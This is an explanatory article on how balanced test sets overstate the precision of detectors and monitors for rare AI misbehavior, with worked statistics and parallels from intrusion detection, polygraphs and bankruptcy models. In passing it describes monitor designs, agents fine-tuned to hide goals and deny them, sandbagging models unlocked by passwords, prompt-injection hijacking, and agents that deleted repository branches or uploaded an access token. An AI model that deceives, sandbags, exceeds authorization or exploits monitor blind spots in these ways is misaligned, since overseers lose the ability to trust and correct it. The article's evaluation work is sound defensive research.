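# How sampling choices inflate the measured accuracy of detectors for rare AI misbehavior

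## Detectors, rare misbehavior and the measures of accuracy

A misbehavior detector scores or flags an AI model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity so that someone can block or review suspicious cases. Developers run detectors on chatbots and on agents, which are models that execute commands, edit files and call outside services with little supervision. Because misbehavior is rare in ordinary use, researchers test most detectors on datasets in which they have made it common, and the accuracy they measure can differ greatly from the detector's accuracy in deployment.

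### What detectors look for

Deception is the hardest target to define. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses "strategic deception" to mean systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome, which excludes honest errors and hallucinations. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) targets statements that a model itself believes to be false, regardless of intent. This category is broader, as Smith and colleagues note, because a model can state a falsehood without trying to mislead anyone.

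Dangerous assistance is easier to recognize. A user asks for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and the model gives it. Policy violations cover a wider range of behavior, most of it milder. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's early moderation system, which screened for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.

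An attacker can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent can do the attacker's work only by using its tools, so a detector can search the log of its tool calls for signs of hijacking. Agents also do damage with no attacker present. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's incident log, including one agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such agents overeager, meaning that they are trying to help but go beyond what the user authorized.

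### Three kinds of detector

A trained classifier reads text and returns a score or a label. Markov and colleagues built theirs from a GPT model by replacing its last layer with eight small networks, one to score each category of content. Newer safeguard models work similarly. Qwen3Guard labels a prompt safe, controversial or unsafe and may add a category of harm. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, distinguishes safeguards that judge a finished response from those that judge it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned a small Claude model to read the user's prompt and then the reply as it appears, because a reply can look harmless without the prompt that produced it.

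A probe reads no text at all. While a language model processes a passage, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. The simplest probe learns one weight for each number in the list. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the standard form for a passage of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ:

score = σ( b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n )

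Here w is the list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. More elaborate probes replace the plain average, which can dilute a short harmful request inside a very long prompt. Probes take little extra compute because the monitored model has already computed the activations, but running one requires access to the model's internals.

The remaining option is to prompt a language model to act as a monitor. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, show the monitor a task and another model's solution and ask for a yes-or-no judgment; in one variant, the monitor must also quote its evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead ask for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 after each step an agent takes. Designers also choose what the monitor can read. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the monitor sees the user's messages and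 the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. This monitored mode has since become the default on several paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Developers often chain detectors together. In the cascades that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe decides the cases with very high or very low scores and passes the rest to a more expensive language model. The best cascade used the language model for about 8% of queries.

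### The table of outcomes

Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 200 transcripts. Forty contain misbehavior (the positives) and 160 are harmless (the negatives), so the sample share of misbehavior is 20%. The detector flags 50 of the 200 transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior | 30 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 40 |
| Harmless | 20 (false positives, FP) | 140 (true negatives, TN) | 160 |
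| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

All the common measures for a detector that returns yes or no come from these four cells.

| Measure | Formula | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 170/200 = 85% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 30/50 = 60% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 30/40 = 75% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20/160 = 12.5% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 60/90 = 0.67 |

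The names of these measures vary between fields. Recall is also called the true-positive rate or sensitivity. Specificity, 87.5% here, is one minus the false-positive rate. Yang and colleagues report a miss rate, which is one minus recall, and a false alarm rate, which is the false-positive rate.

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures when positives are rare. A detector that never flags anything would score 80% on this test, and 99.9% on traffic with one positive in a thousand. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they checked their human annotators' labels. Agreement between annotators and auditors could be arbitrarily high because almost everything was harmless and both groups labeled it that way. The researchers switched to F1, computed on small samples chosen to be rich in suspected violations.

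F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either of them is low. But F1 ignores true negatives, so a detector can earn a high score by flagging everything if the test set has hardly any harmless cases. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found an example in a Polish safety benchmark where 97% of the texts count as crime-related. A classifier that labels every input as crime, and never flags any other harm, scores an F1 of 0.910 there when results are pooled across five categories of harm.

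Precision matters most to the person who reviews alerts. In the example, 30 of the 50 alerts are worth the reviewer's time. Someone worried about misses needs recall, because the detector missed ten cases of misbehavior and reviewing the alerts would not reveal them. A detector can have high recall and very low precision. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B, when shown only the user's prompt, had a recall of 0.731 and a precision of 0.052. It caught nearly three quarters of the unsafe interactions, but about 19 of every 20 alerts were false. The test was hard on the classifier because its developers had trained it on different definitions of harm, but a team using it this way would still have had the same alerts to review.

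Recall is calculated only from the top row of the table of outcomes, and the false-positive rate only from the row for harmless cases. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on how many positives the tester chose to include.

### Thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors return a score, and a case counts as flagged if its score is at or above a threshold that somebody has to pick. Changing the threshold can change precision and recall even though the detector and its scores stay the same. If the researcher in the example raises the threshold, the detector might flag 20 positives and 4 negatives, so precision rises to 83% and recall falls to 50%. With a low threshold, it might flag 36 positives and 48 negatives, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 90%.

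Teams choose thresholds in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues set one so that their classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs at the 99th percentile of the scores of harmless steps, which fixes the false-positive rate at 1%, but they computed that percentile on the same test data they used to measure recall. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. They gave false-positive rates on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, miss rates a weight of 5, and false-positive rates on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. These weights reflect a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, and a team that judged differently would get a different threshold from the same probe.

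AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without committing to any threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. Equivalently, AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counting half. The example has 40 positives and 160 negatives, which make 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs. If the positives score higher in 5,632 of them, counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.88. Random scores give about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

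Because AUROC covers every threshold, it gives weight to many that nobody would use, such as one that flags 40% of harmless traffic. Two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC and perform very differently at the thresholds people would use. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes and language-model monitors on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something harmful as well. The best AUROC for a probe was 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. But on the agent where the difference was largest, one of the probes flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after the harmful task began than a leading monitor did, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Recall at a stated, low false-positive rate is therefore more informative for anyone who plans to deploy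 a detector.

### Where test cases come from

Red-team examples come from deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to provoke misbehavior. To test cyberattack detection, Kramár and colleagues used attack prompts that security experts had selected and labeled, then disguised them with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They also had Gemini rewrite each attack as part of a story, and checked automatically that the model's reply to the disguised version was still harmful.

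Researchers usually get examples of deception through role-play. In one common scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and if it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Smith and colleagues examine at length the disputed question of whether a model that lies in such a scenario is deceiving anyone or only following a script.

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave, and they call the result a model organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. One recommends a fictional cloud provider to business customers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the organisms underperform on purpose unless they receive a password. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one organism, Cedar. On another, Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was underperforming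 than when it had the password. A probe's success on one organism is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

Paired synthetic examples give the tester the most control. Yang and colleagues assembled 1,505 cases of misbehavior and matched each with a harmless response to the same request, for a total of 3,010 examples. Some pairs consist of a secure and an insecure program for the same job. For others, the researchers added a misleading cue to a question and kept the case only if the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the cued wrong answer with it. That procedure rules out ordinary mistakes. The pairing also means that misbehavior makes up exactly half of the sample.

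Many teams use public benchmarks, whose designers decide how much of each harm to include. The tests in *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a compact safety classifier, include HarmBench, BeaverTails and XSTest, which balances harmful requests against safe ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a 1% failure rate means something different for a common harm than for a rare one, and reweights benchmark results by how often each category appears in WildChat.

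Logged traffic is the closest thing to deployment, but it supplies negatives far more readily than positives. Anthropic tested its coding monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, but had only 52 real overeager actions to test it on. An action entered the smaller set only if an agent attempted something dangerous in a live session and somebody noticed, saved and labeled it. The company added 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

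### Why researchers oversample

Random samples must be very large to include many examples of rare content. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At those rates, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would have about a 67% chance of containing no self-harm and about an 84% chance of containing no threatening hate. To collect 100 examples of self-harm, annotators would have to read around 250,000 prompts.

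Measuring recall precisely requires many positives. If the true recall is 80%, a test with 50 positives has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points, and a test with 1,000 positives has one of about 2.5. Adding more negatives does not narrow this margin.

Training raises the same difficulty, since a classifier learns little about a category from few examples. Markov and colleagues therefore used their current model to help select passages for annotation. Alongside some random passages, they included ones that the model scored highly or was uncertain about. About 40% of the model-selected passages violated at least one category, against 3.4% of a purely random sample, and the yield for threatening hate rose 22-fold. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their training set of 163,016 transcripts exactly between falsehood and honesty. They produced many of the lies through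 games, pressure and disreputable personas, because models rarely deceive unprompted.

Oversampling is therefore a sensible response to scarcity, but the resulting test set can differ from deployment in two ways that need different remedies. The first is the ratio of positives to negatives. If the 40 positives and 160 negatives in the example are representative of those in deployment, and only their ratio is different, then the measured recall and false-positive rate still hold, and anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the precision.

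Measured accuracy also depends on whether each class in the test resembles its counterpart in deployment, and recalculating the old test's results can't correct a mismatch. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how often ProtectAI v2, a detector of prompt injection, flagged harmless cases. It flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of outputs from agents' tools in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. A developer who had tested it only on web pages and emails could have underestimated the false-alarm rate on these tool outputs by a factor of more than twenty, even if they knew the exact base rate of attacks.

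## How the share of misbehavior in a test set changes reported precision

If a test set differs from deployment only in its ratio of positives to negatives, researchers can calculate the precision at any base rate from the measured recall and false-positive rate.

### Precision at a given base rate

Call the base rate π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. Out of N cases in deployment, πN are positives, and the detector flags a fraction R of them. The other (1 − π)N are negatives, and it flags a fraction F of those. In the ratio of true alerts to all alerts, N cancels:

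precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given misbehavior into the probability of misbehavior given an alert. Dividing true alerts by false ones gives a form that is easier to use:

odds that an alert is true = π / (1 − π) × R / F

Odds of x to 1 mean a probability of x / (1 + x), so odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 4/5. The first factor depends only on the traffic, and the second depends only on the detector.

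Take a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so that R / F is 90. This is what it would do with a million cases:

| Share of positives | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of false alerts barely changes across the last three rows, because nearly all the traffic in each is harmless. The number of true alerts falls tenfold from each row to the next.

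Better recall would hardly raise precision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector that caught every positive would still have a precision of only 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with recall still at 90%, would raise precision to 47.4%. About half the alerts are true when the false-positive rate equals the base rate times the recall. For this detector, that false-positive rate is 0.09% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.009% at 1 in 10,000.

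The base rate, recall and false-positive rate must all refer to the same unit, whether that is a tool call, a message or a whole transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of harmless steps. If errors on different steps were independent, an agent that took 50 harmless steps would trigger at least one false alert about 40% of the time. Errors within a transcript probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but a team that reviews whole transcripts still can't use 1% as its false-positive rate.

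### Precedents in intrusion detection and polygraph screening

Computer security had this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a site whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffer two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are positives. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach 66% precision. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision would be about 2%. Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests and found several detectors whose false-positive rates were ten to a thousand times too high.

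Polygraph researchers had made the argument earlier. Murphy's *Detecting Infrequent Deception* (1987) showed that screening for rare deception would require far more accuracy than even the polygraph's strongest supporters claimed, with severe limits at base rates below 10%. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), from a committee that included Murphy, compared criminal investigations with employee screening. Suppose a test has an AUROC of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the deceptive people. If half of those tested are deceptive, 81% of the people who fail are deceptive. If 1 in 1,000 are, the figure is 0.4%. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) gave two reasons for the committee's advice against using the polygraph to screen employees. Very few employees are offenders, and the test is probably less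 accurate in screening than in criminal investigations.

*Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems* (2019) criticized papers on automated lie detectors for leaving out the base rate and so overstating how useful the detectors would be.

### Converting a published precision

Many papers report precision without the false-positive rate. A reader who knows the sample share s can still convert the figure, because dividing the published odds by the sample odds leaves R / F:

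odds in deployment = odds in the test × [π / (1 − π)] / [s / (1 − s)]

A precision of 95% on a balanced test means odds of 19 to 1. Dividing by the sample odds of 1 and multiplying by the deployment odds of 1/999, for a rate of 1 in 1,000, gives 19/999, or a precision of 1.9%. The method works for any sample share. The test of 200 transcripts described earlier had a precision of 60% (odds of 1.5), and positives made up 20% of the sample (odds of 0.25). R / F was therefore 1.5 / 0.25 = 6, and at 1 in 1,000 the same detector would have a precision of about 0.6%.

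Small differences between high precisions on a balanced test can become large when the figures are converted to a lower rate of misbehavior. Two detectors with precisions of 99% and 99.9% on a balanced test would have precisions of 9% and 50% if misbehavior occurred in 1 in 1,000 cases. Rounding the reported precision to the nearest percent may therefore remove detail that a deploying team needs.

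A published precision of 100% can't be converted to the precision at a different share of misbehavior, because it shows only that the detector flagged no negatives in the test. The true false-positive rate could be zero or just small. When a detector flags none of n negatives, the upper 95% confidence limit on that rate is about 3/n. With 300 negatives, the rate could be as high as 1%, the same as for the detector in the first example.

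The calculation also needs a base rate, which a team can estimate by labeling a random sample of its own traffic. If nobody has done that, it makes sense to convert the precision at several plausible base rates. The same ratio of odds can correct the probability that a detector assigns to an individual case, if the detector was trained on an oversampled set.

### Which measures depend on the sample share

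For the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the measures that use a single threshold behave as follows.

| Measure | Balanced test | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |

As misbehavior becomes rarer in the test set, precision falls sharply but accuracy rises, because most cases are now harmless and the detector classifies 99% of those correctly. Accuracy stays constant only if recall equals specificity. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives a small example in which both are 60%. Reducing the positives from 10 to 5 in a set of 20 cases leaves accuracy at 60% but lowers precision from 60% to 33%.

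Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so it ignores the sample share. F1 depends on it through precision. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through features of their activations, removes the dependence by computing F1 at a fixed reference share. In the notation used here:

F1 at base rate π = 2R / (1 + R + F(1 − π)/π)

AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve both cover every threshold, but only the second changes with the share of misbehavior in the test set. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Random scores give an area equal to the share of positives, so the baseline drops from 0.5 on a balanced set to 0.001 when 1 in 1,000 examples is positive.

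AUROC stays constant only if the added or removed cases are typical of their class. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested this on a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. When they added negatives at random, AUROC did not change. When they added only copies of the lowest-scoring negative, it rose toward 1 without any change to the model. A test set full of obviously harmless cases will inflate a detector's AUROC in the same way.

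### What a stable AUROC can hide

A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate can't show whether a detector is usable at a particular base rate. The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the committee's report, lists false alarms per true detection for tests of different quality. With an AUROC of 0.90 and a recall of 80%, there are 0.21 false alarms per detection when half the people tested are deceptive, 21 when 1 in 100 is deceptive, and 208 when 1 in 1,000 is. A weaker test with an AUROC of 0.80 would produce 452 at 1 in 1,000, so the base rate matters far more than the difference between the two tests. The figures assume bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, and the committee warned against taking them literally, but it expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

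McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give a formula that helps explain why AUROC is so insensitive to the share of misbehavior in a test set. AUROC equals one minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of each positive in turn.

A detector might be tested on four positives and 1,000 negatives, with no negatives scoring above the highest positive, one above the second, 10 above the third and 100 above the fourth. The false-positive rates at those four scores are 0, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the AUROC is 0.972. The fourth positive accounts for about nine tenths of the shortfall from a perfect score. If an improved detector scored only one negative above the third positive instead of 10, AUROC would rise by about 0.002. But at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the precision of a threshold that catches three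 of the four positives would rise from 7% to 43%.

Richardson and colleagues, using a design from Saito and Rehmsmeier, simulated two classifiers that both have an AUROC of 0.80 but differ widely in recall at low false-positive rates. In the first, the positives are spread evenly over the whole range of scores and the negatives cluster toward the bottom. In the second, the negatives are spread evenly and the positives cluster toward the top. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first classifier has a recall of 32% and the second 4%. At a rate of 0.1%, recall falls to 18% and 0.4%.

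Richardson and colleagues recommend computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a maximum false-positive rate, and use 10% themselves. This separates the two classifiers, but 10% is much too high for rare misbehavior. If 1 in 1,000 cases is misbehavior, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate and perfect recall would have a precision of about 1%. Recall at a false-positive rate close to the base rate is more useful, because the numbers of true and false alerts start to become similar at roughly that rate.

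Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless cases. With 1,000 negatives, a rate of 0.1% is a single false alert. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 negatives with no false alerts. Harmless traffic is easy to collect, so the work is mostly computing and labeling.

### Recomputing average precision

Average precision is the usual way to estimate the area under the precision-recall curve. It takes the precision at the threshold set by each positive and averages them. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, show how to compute precision for a chosen base rate by giving each false positive a weight:

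calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − π) / π]

On a balanced test, each false positive counts as 999 when the chosen base rate is 1 in 1,000. Averaging the calibrated precisions gives average precision at that base rate. For the test with four positives and 1,000 negatives, the steps are:

| Positives caught | Negatives flagged | Precision at 1 in 2 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
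|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 99.8% | 33.4% |
| 3 | 10 | 98.7% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 100 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Average precision | | 0.97 | 0.35 |

The recomputed average precision depends heavily on the few highest-scoring negatives. If the negative that outranks the second positive had also outranked the first, average precision at a misbehavior rate of 1 in 1,000 would be 0.15, while the figure for the balanced test set would still round to 0.97. A value recomputed from a small test set therefore needs a wide margin of error.

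Siblini and colleagues tested their calibration method on card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. Its results closely matched the average of 1,000 runs of a slower approach, which discards cases at random until the set has the desired share of fraud. They suggest calibrating to the lowest expected base rate before a deployment, to see the worst case. They also warn against calibrating to 50% by default. On four datasets with under 1% positives, doing so produced model rankings closer to those from AUROC than to those from ordinary precision-based measures.

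The method requires the detector's scores, or at least recall and the false-positive rate at many thresholds, so a published average precision isn't enough. Richardson and colleagues tried three ways to correct average precision alone: subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling between it and 1. All three failed because the effect of the share of positives depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

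### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers believe that precision-recall curves are better than ROC curves when positives are rare, a view Saito and Rehmsmeier made a well-known case for. With rare positives, a classifier's ROC curve can run close to the top-left corner even though most of its alerts would be false, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the classifier is reliable. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) still advises that ROC curves can mislead when classes are imbalanced and that precision-recall curves may be preferable.

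Richardson and colleagues reply that class imbalance does not inflate AUROC. They simulated three classifiers on sets of 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same, while the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically. In their view, the ROC curve describes the classifier itself, while the precision-recall curve describes how it performs on one particular dataset. They trace the confusion to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves could look too optimistic on skewed data.

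McDermott and colleagues compare how AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve change when a developer corrects a single ranking error, in which a positive scores just below a negative. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more near the top. The choice of metric therefore depends on which mistakes matter most, whatever the share of positives. The researchers searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

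Average precision is a good choice for a team that can review only the highest-scoring cases, because mistakes near the top matter most to that team. This holds only if average precision is computed at the deployment base rate. On a balanced test set, it can be 0.97 for a detector that would produce more false alarms in deployment than the team could review. Even when computed at the deployment base rate, average precision does not measure the reviewers' workload. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus, notes that a clinic cannot tell how many false alarms to expect from the area under either the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve.

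McDermott and colleagues prefer AUROC when misses are especially harmful, because the threshold will then be low and ranking mistakes among low-scoring examples will matter. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a low threshold produces too many alerts for people to read, so this advice suits a first stage that uses little compute and passes its alerts to another detector.

They also found that in a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, choosing models by precision-recall area favored the first group. In the more realistic version of the experiment, it made the ranking within the second group worse. The effect was weaker on real datasets, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. A developer who tunes a detector for several kinds of harm on pooled average precision could similarly make it better at detecting harassment, say, but worse at detecting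 a rarer and more serious harm.

### PreAct-Bench

Benchmarks of AI monitors seldom report precision at a realistic base rate, but *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does. It contains 1,000 paired ethical and unethical trajectories, which are step-by-step plans for tasks in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. The monitor is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict whether the plan will become unethical. In one example, a professor standardizes grading for a large course, and the hidden steps show that the purpose is to raise the marks of chosen students.

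The researchers first scored monitors by F1 on the balanced set. They then recomputed precision at a base rate of 8%.

| Monitor | F1, balanced | Miss rate | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 0.349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 0.445 |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 in this group, but if 8% of plans were unethical, about two thirds of its alerts would be false. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alerts but misses 31% of the unethical plans. Combining each monitor's recall with its precision at 8% gives an F1 of about 0.50 for Gemma3-27B and 0.82 for GPT-5.4, which puts GPT-5.4 ahead. The researchers wanted a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, and no monitor in their main comparison met both.

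A monitor can have a higher F1 than another on a balanced test but much lower precision when misbehavior is rare. In four of the five domains, the smaller Gemma3-4B flagged all or nearly all of the unethical plans, but its precision was 0.080, the same as the 8% base rate. A monitor that flags every plan would have the same precision, and its F1 on a balanced test would be 0.667, which is what Gemma3-4B scored. gpt-oss-120B had a balanced F1 of only 0.455, but its precision at the 8% base rate was 0.896.

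The 8% comes from studies of malicious requests by chatbot users. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this is a stand-in for the rate at which models themselves misbehave, which nobody had measured for this purpose. If the real rate were 1 in 1,000, Gemma3-27B's precision would be about 0.6%. GPT-5.4's precision is harder to predict because its perfect score is based on a limited number of harmless plans. The miss rates imply about 200 unethical plans in each domain, and so about 1,000 ethical counterparts in all. A monitor that flags none of those 1,000 could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would lower GPT-5.4's precision to about 19% if 1 in 1,000 plans were unethical.

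## What bankruptcy and takeover research learned from balanced samples

Researchers who predict corporate failure have built models from balanced samples since the 1960s, but they took almost twenty years to work out how this affected their results. Balancing is tempting because failures are rare. *On Unbalanced Sampling in Bankruptcy Prediction* (Gruszczyński, 2019) lists 19 European countries in which between 0.1% and 1.6% of companies filed for bankruptcy in 2017.

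### Altman's pairs

The best-known bankruptcy model is the Z-score, which the finance professor Edward Altman published in 1968. Altman (2000), in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, retells how he built it. He took 33 American manufacturers that had filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965 and paired them with 33 that had survived, choosing the survivors at random within the same industries and size ranges. He then used discriminant analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of several variables that best separates two groups. In its usual form, the result is:

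Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅

X₁, X₂ and X₃ are working capital, retained earnings and operating profit, each divided by total assets. X₄ is the market value of the firm's shares divided by its liabilities, and X₅ is sales divided by total assets. A lower score indicates a higher risk of bankruptcy, and a threshold of 2.675 gave the fewest errors.

The model classified 95% of the 66 firms correctly using accounts from the last year before bankruptcy. It caught 31 of the 33 failures and wrongly flagged one healthy firm. Altman warned that these figures were biased upward, because he had chosen the five ratios from 22 candidates using the same firms. But the model then caught 24 of 25 new bankrupt firms, so its high recall was not limited to the original sample.

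The false-positive rate was much worse outside the original sample. Altman tested the model on 66 manufacturers that had lost money in 1958 or 1961 without going bankrupt. It flagged 14 of them, or 21%, compared with 3% of the healthy firms in the original sample. He later recommended a stricter threshold of 1.81, but more than 20% of American industrial firms scored below it in 1999.

If 1% of firms fail, the recall and false-positive rate from the original 66 firms imply a precision of roughly 24%. At the 1.81 threshold, the model caught 84% of the firms that defaulted on their bonds in 1997–1999. If it flagged 20% of all firms and 1% failed, its precision would be roughly 4%. The 24% estimate already accounts for the rarity of failure, so most of the drop to 4% comes from healthy firms that looked worse than the ones Altman had sampled.

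### Ohlson's larger sample

Ohlson (1980), in *Financial Ratios and the Probabilistic Prediction of Bankruptcy*, used 105 bankrupt industrial firms and 2,058 survivors instead of matched pairs, so failures made up just under 5% of the sample. He also replaced discriminant analysis with a logit model, which converts a weighted sum of variables into a probability.

Ohlson's model missed 12.4% of the bankrupt firms and flagged 17.4% of the survivors at a probability threshold of 0.038, which minimized the sum of the two error rates. Altman's model had missed 6% of the bankrupt firms and flagged 3% of the survivors. Ohlson's error rates imply that his model flagged about 92 bankrupt firms and 358 survivors in his sample, for a precision of about 20%.

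The larger share of healthy firms cannot by itself explain the higher error rates, because each rate is calculated within one group. Ohlson's firms came from a different period, and his model did not use share prices. His survivors also included many weak firms of the kind that the Z-score later misclassified.

Begley, Ming and Watts (1996), in *Bankruptcy classification errors in the 1980s*, found that Altman's and Ohlson's models both did worse on data from the 1980s, even with re-estimated weights, and that Ohlson's original version performed best overall. Skogsvik and Skogsvik (2013), in *On the choice based sample bias in probabilistic bankruptcy prediction*, suggest that Ohlson's more realistic sample may have helped. The comparison can't establish that, because the two models also differ in their variables and statistical method.

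A model fitted to a realistic sample can still lose accuracy when the economy changes. Oberhößel (2026), in *Validity of traditional bankruptcy prediction models during crisis periods*, applied the original Z-score and Ohlson's original model to American companies from 1998 to 2022 and found that both had become substantially less accurate. Re-estimating the weights restored useful accuracy to Ohlson's model but not to the original Z-score. Debt had lost much of its predictive weight, while repeated losses had become a far stronger sign of failure.

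### Zmijewski's two biases

Few researchers followed Ohlson's example. Mark Zmijewski surveyed earlier work in *Methodological Issues Related to the Estimation of Financial Distress Prediction Models* (1984). According to Watson's *Financial Distress Modelling Revisited* (1999), Zmijewski found eleven studies in which exactly half of the firms had failed and three in which fewer than 40% had.

Zmijewski distinguished two ways such samples can mislead. One is choice-based sample bias, which arises when a firm's chance of entering the sample depends on whether it failed. A researcher who pairs every bankrupt firm with one healthy firm creates this bias deliberately and knows exactly what share of the sample is bankrupt.

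Sample selection bias arises when researchers drop firms with incomplete data. If failing firms are more likely to have gaps in their accounts, the failures left in the sample are the better-documented ones, which may differ from the rest. The researcher did not choose this pattern and may not know how it skews the sample. Watson, for example, identified 255 failed British companies but could use only 137, because the others were missing from a database or lacked some variables. Many healthy companies also had incomplete data, so he couldn't tell whether the problem was worse among the failures.

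Zmijewski studied the first bias by varying the number of healthy firms in the sample and estimating a probit model each time. (Probit resembles logit but uses the normal curve to produce probabilities.) According to Gruszczyński's summary, the bias declined as bankrupt firms' share of the sample approached their share of the population.

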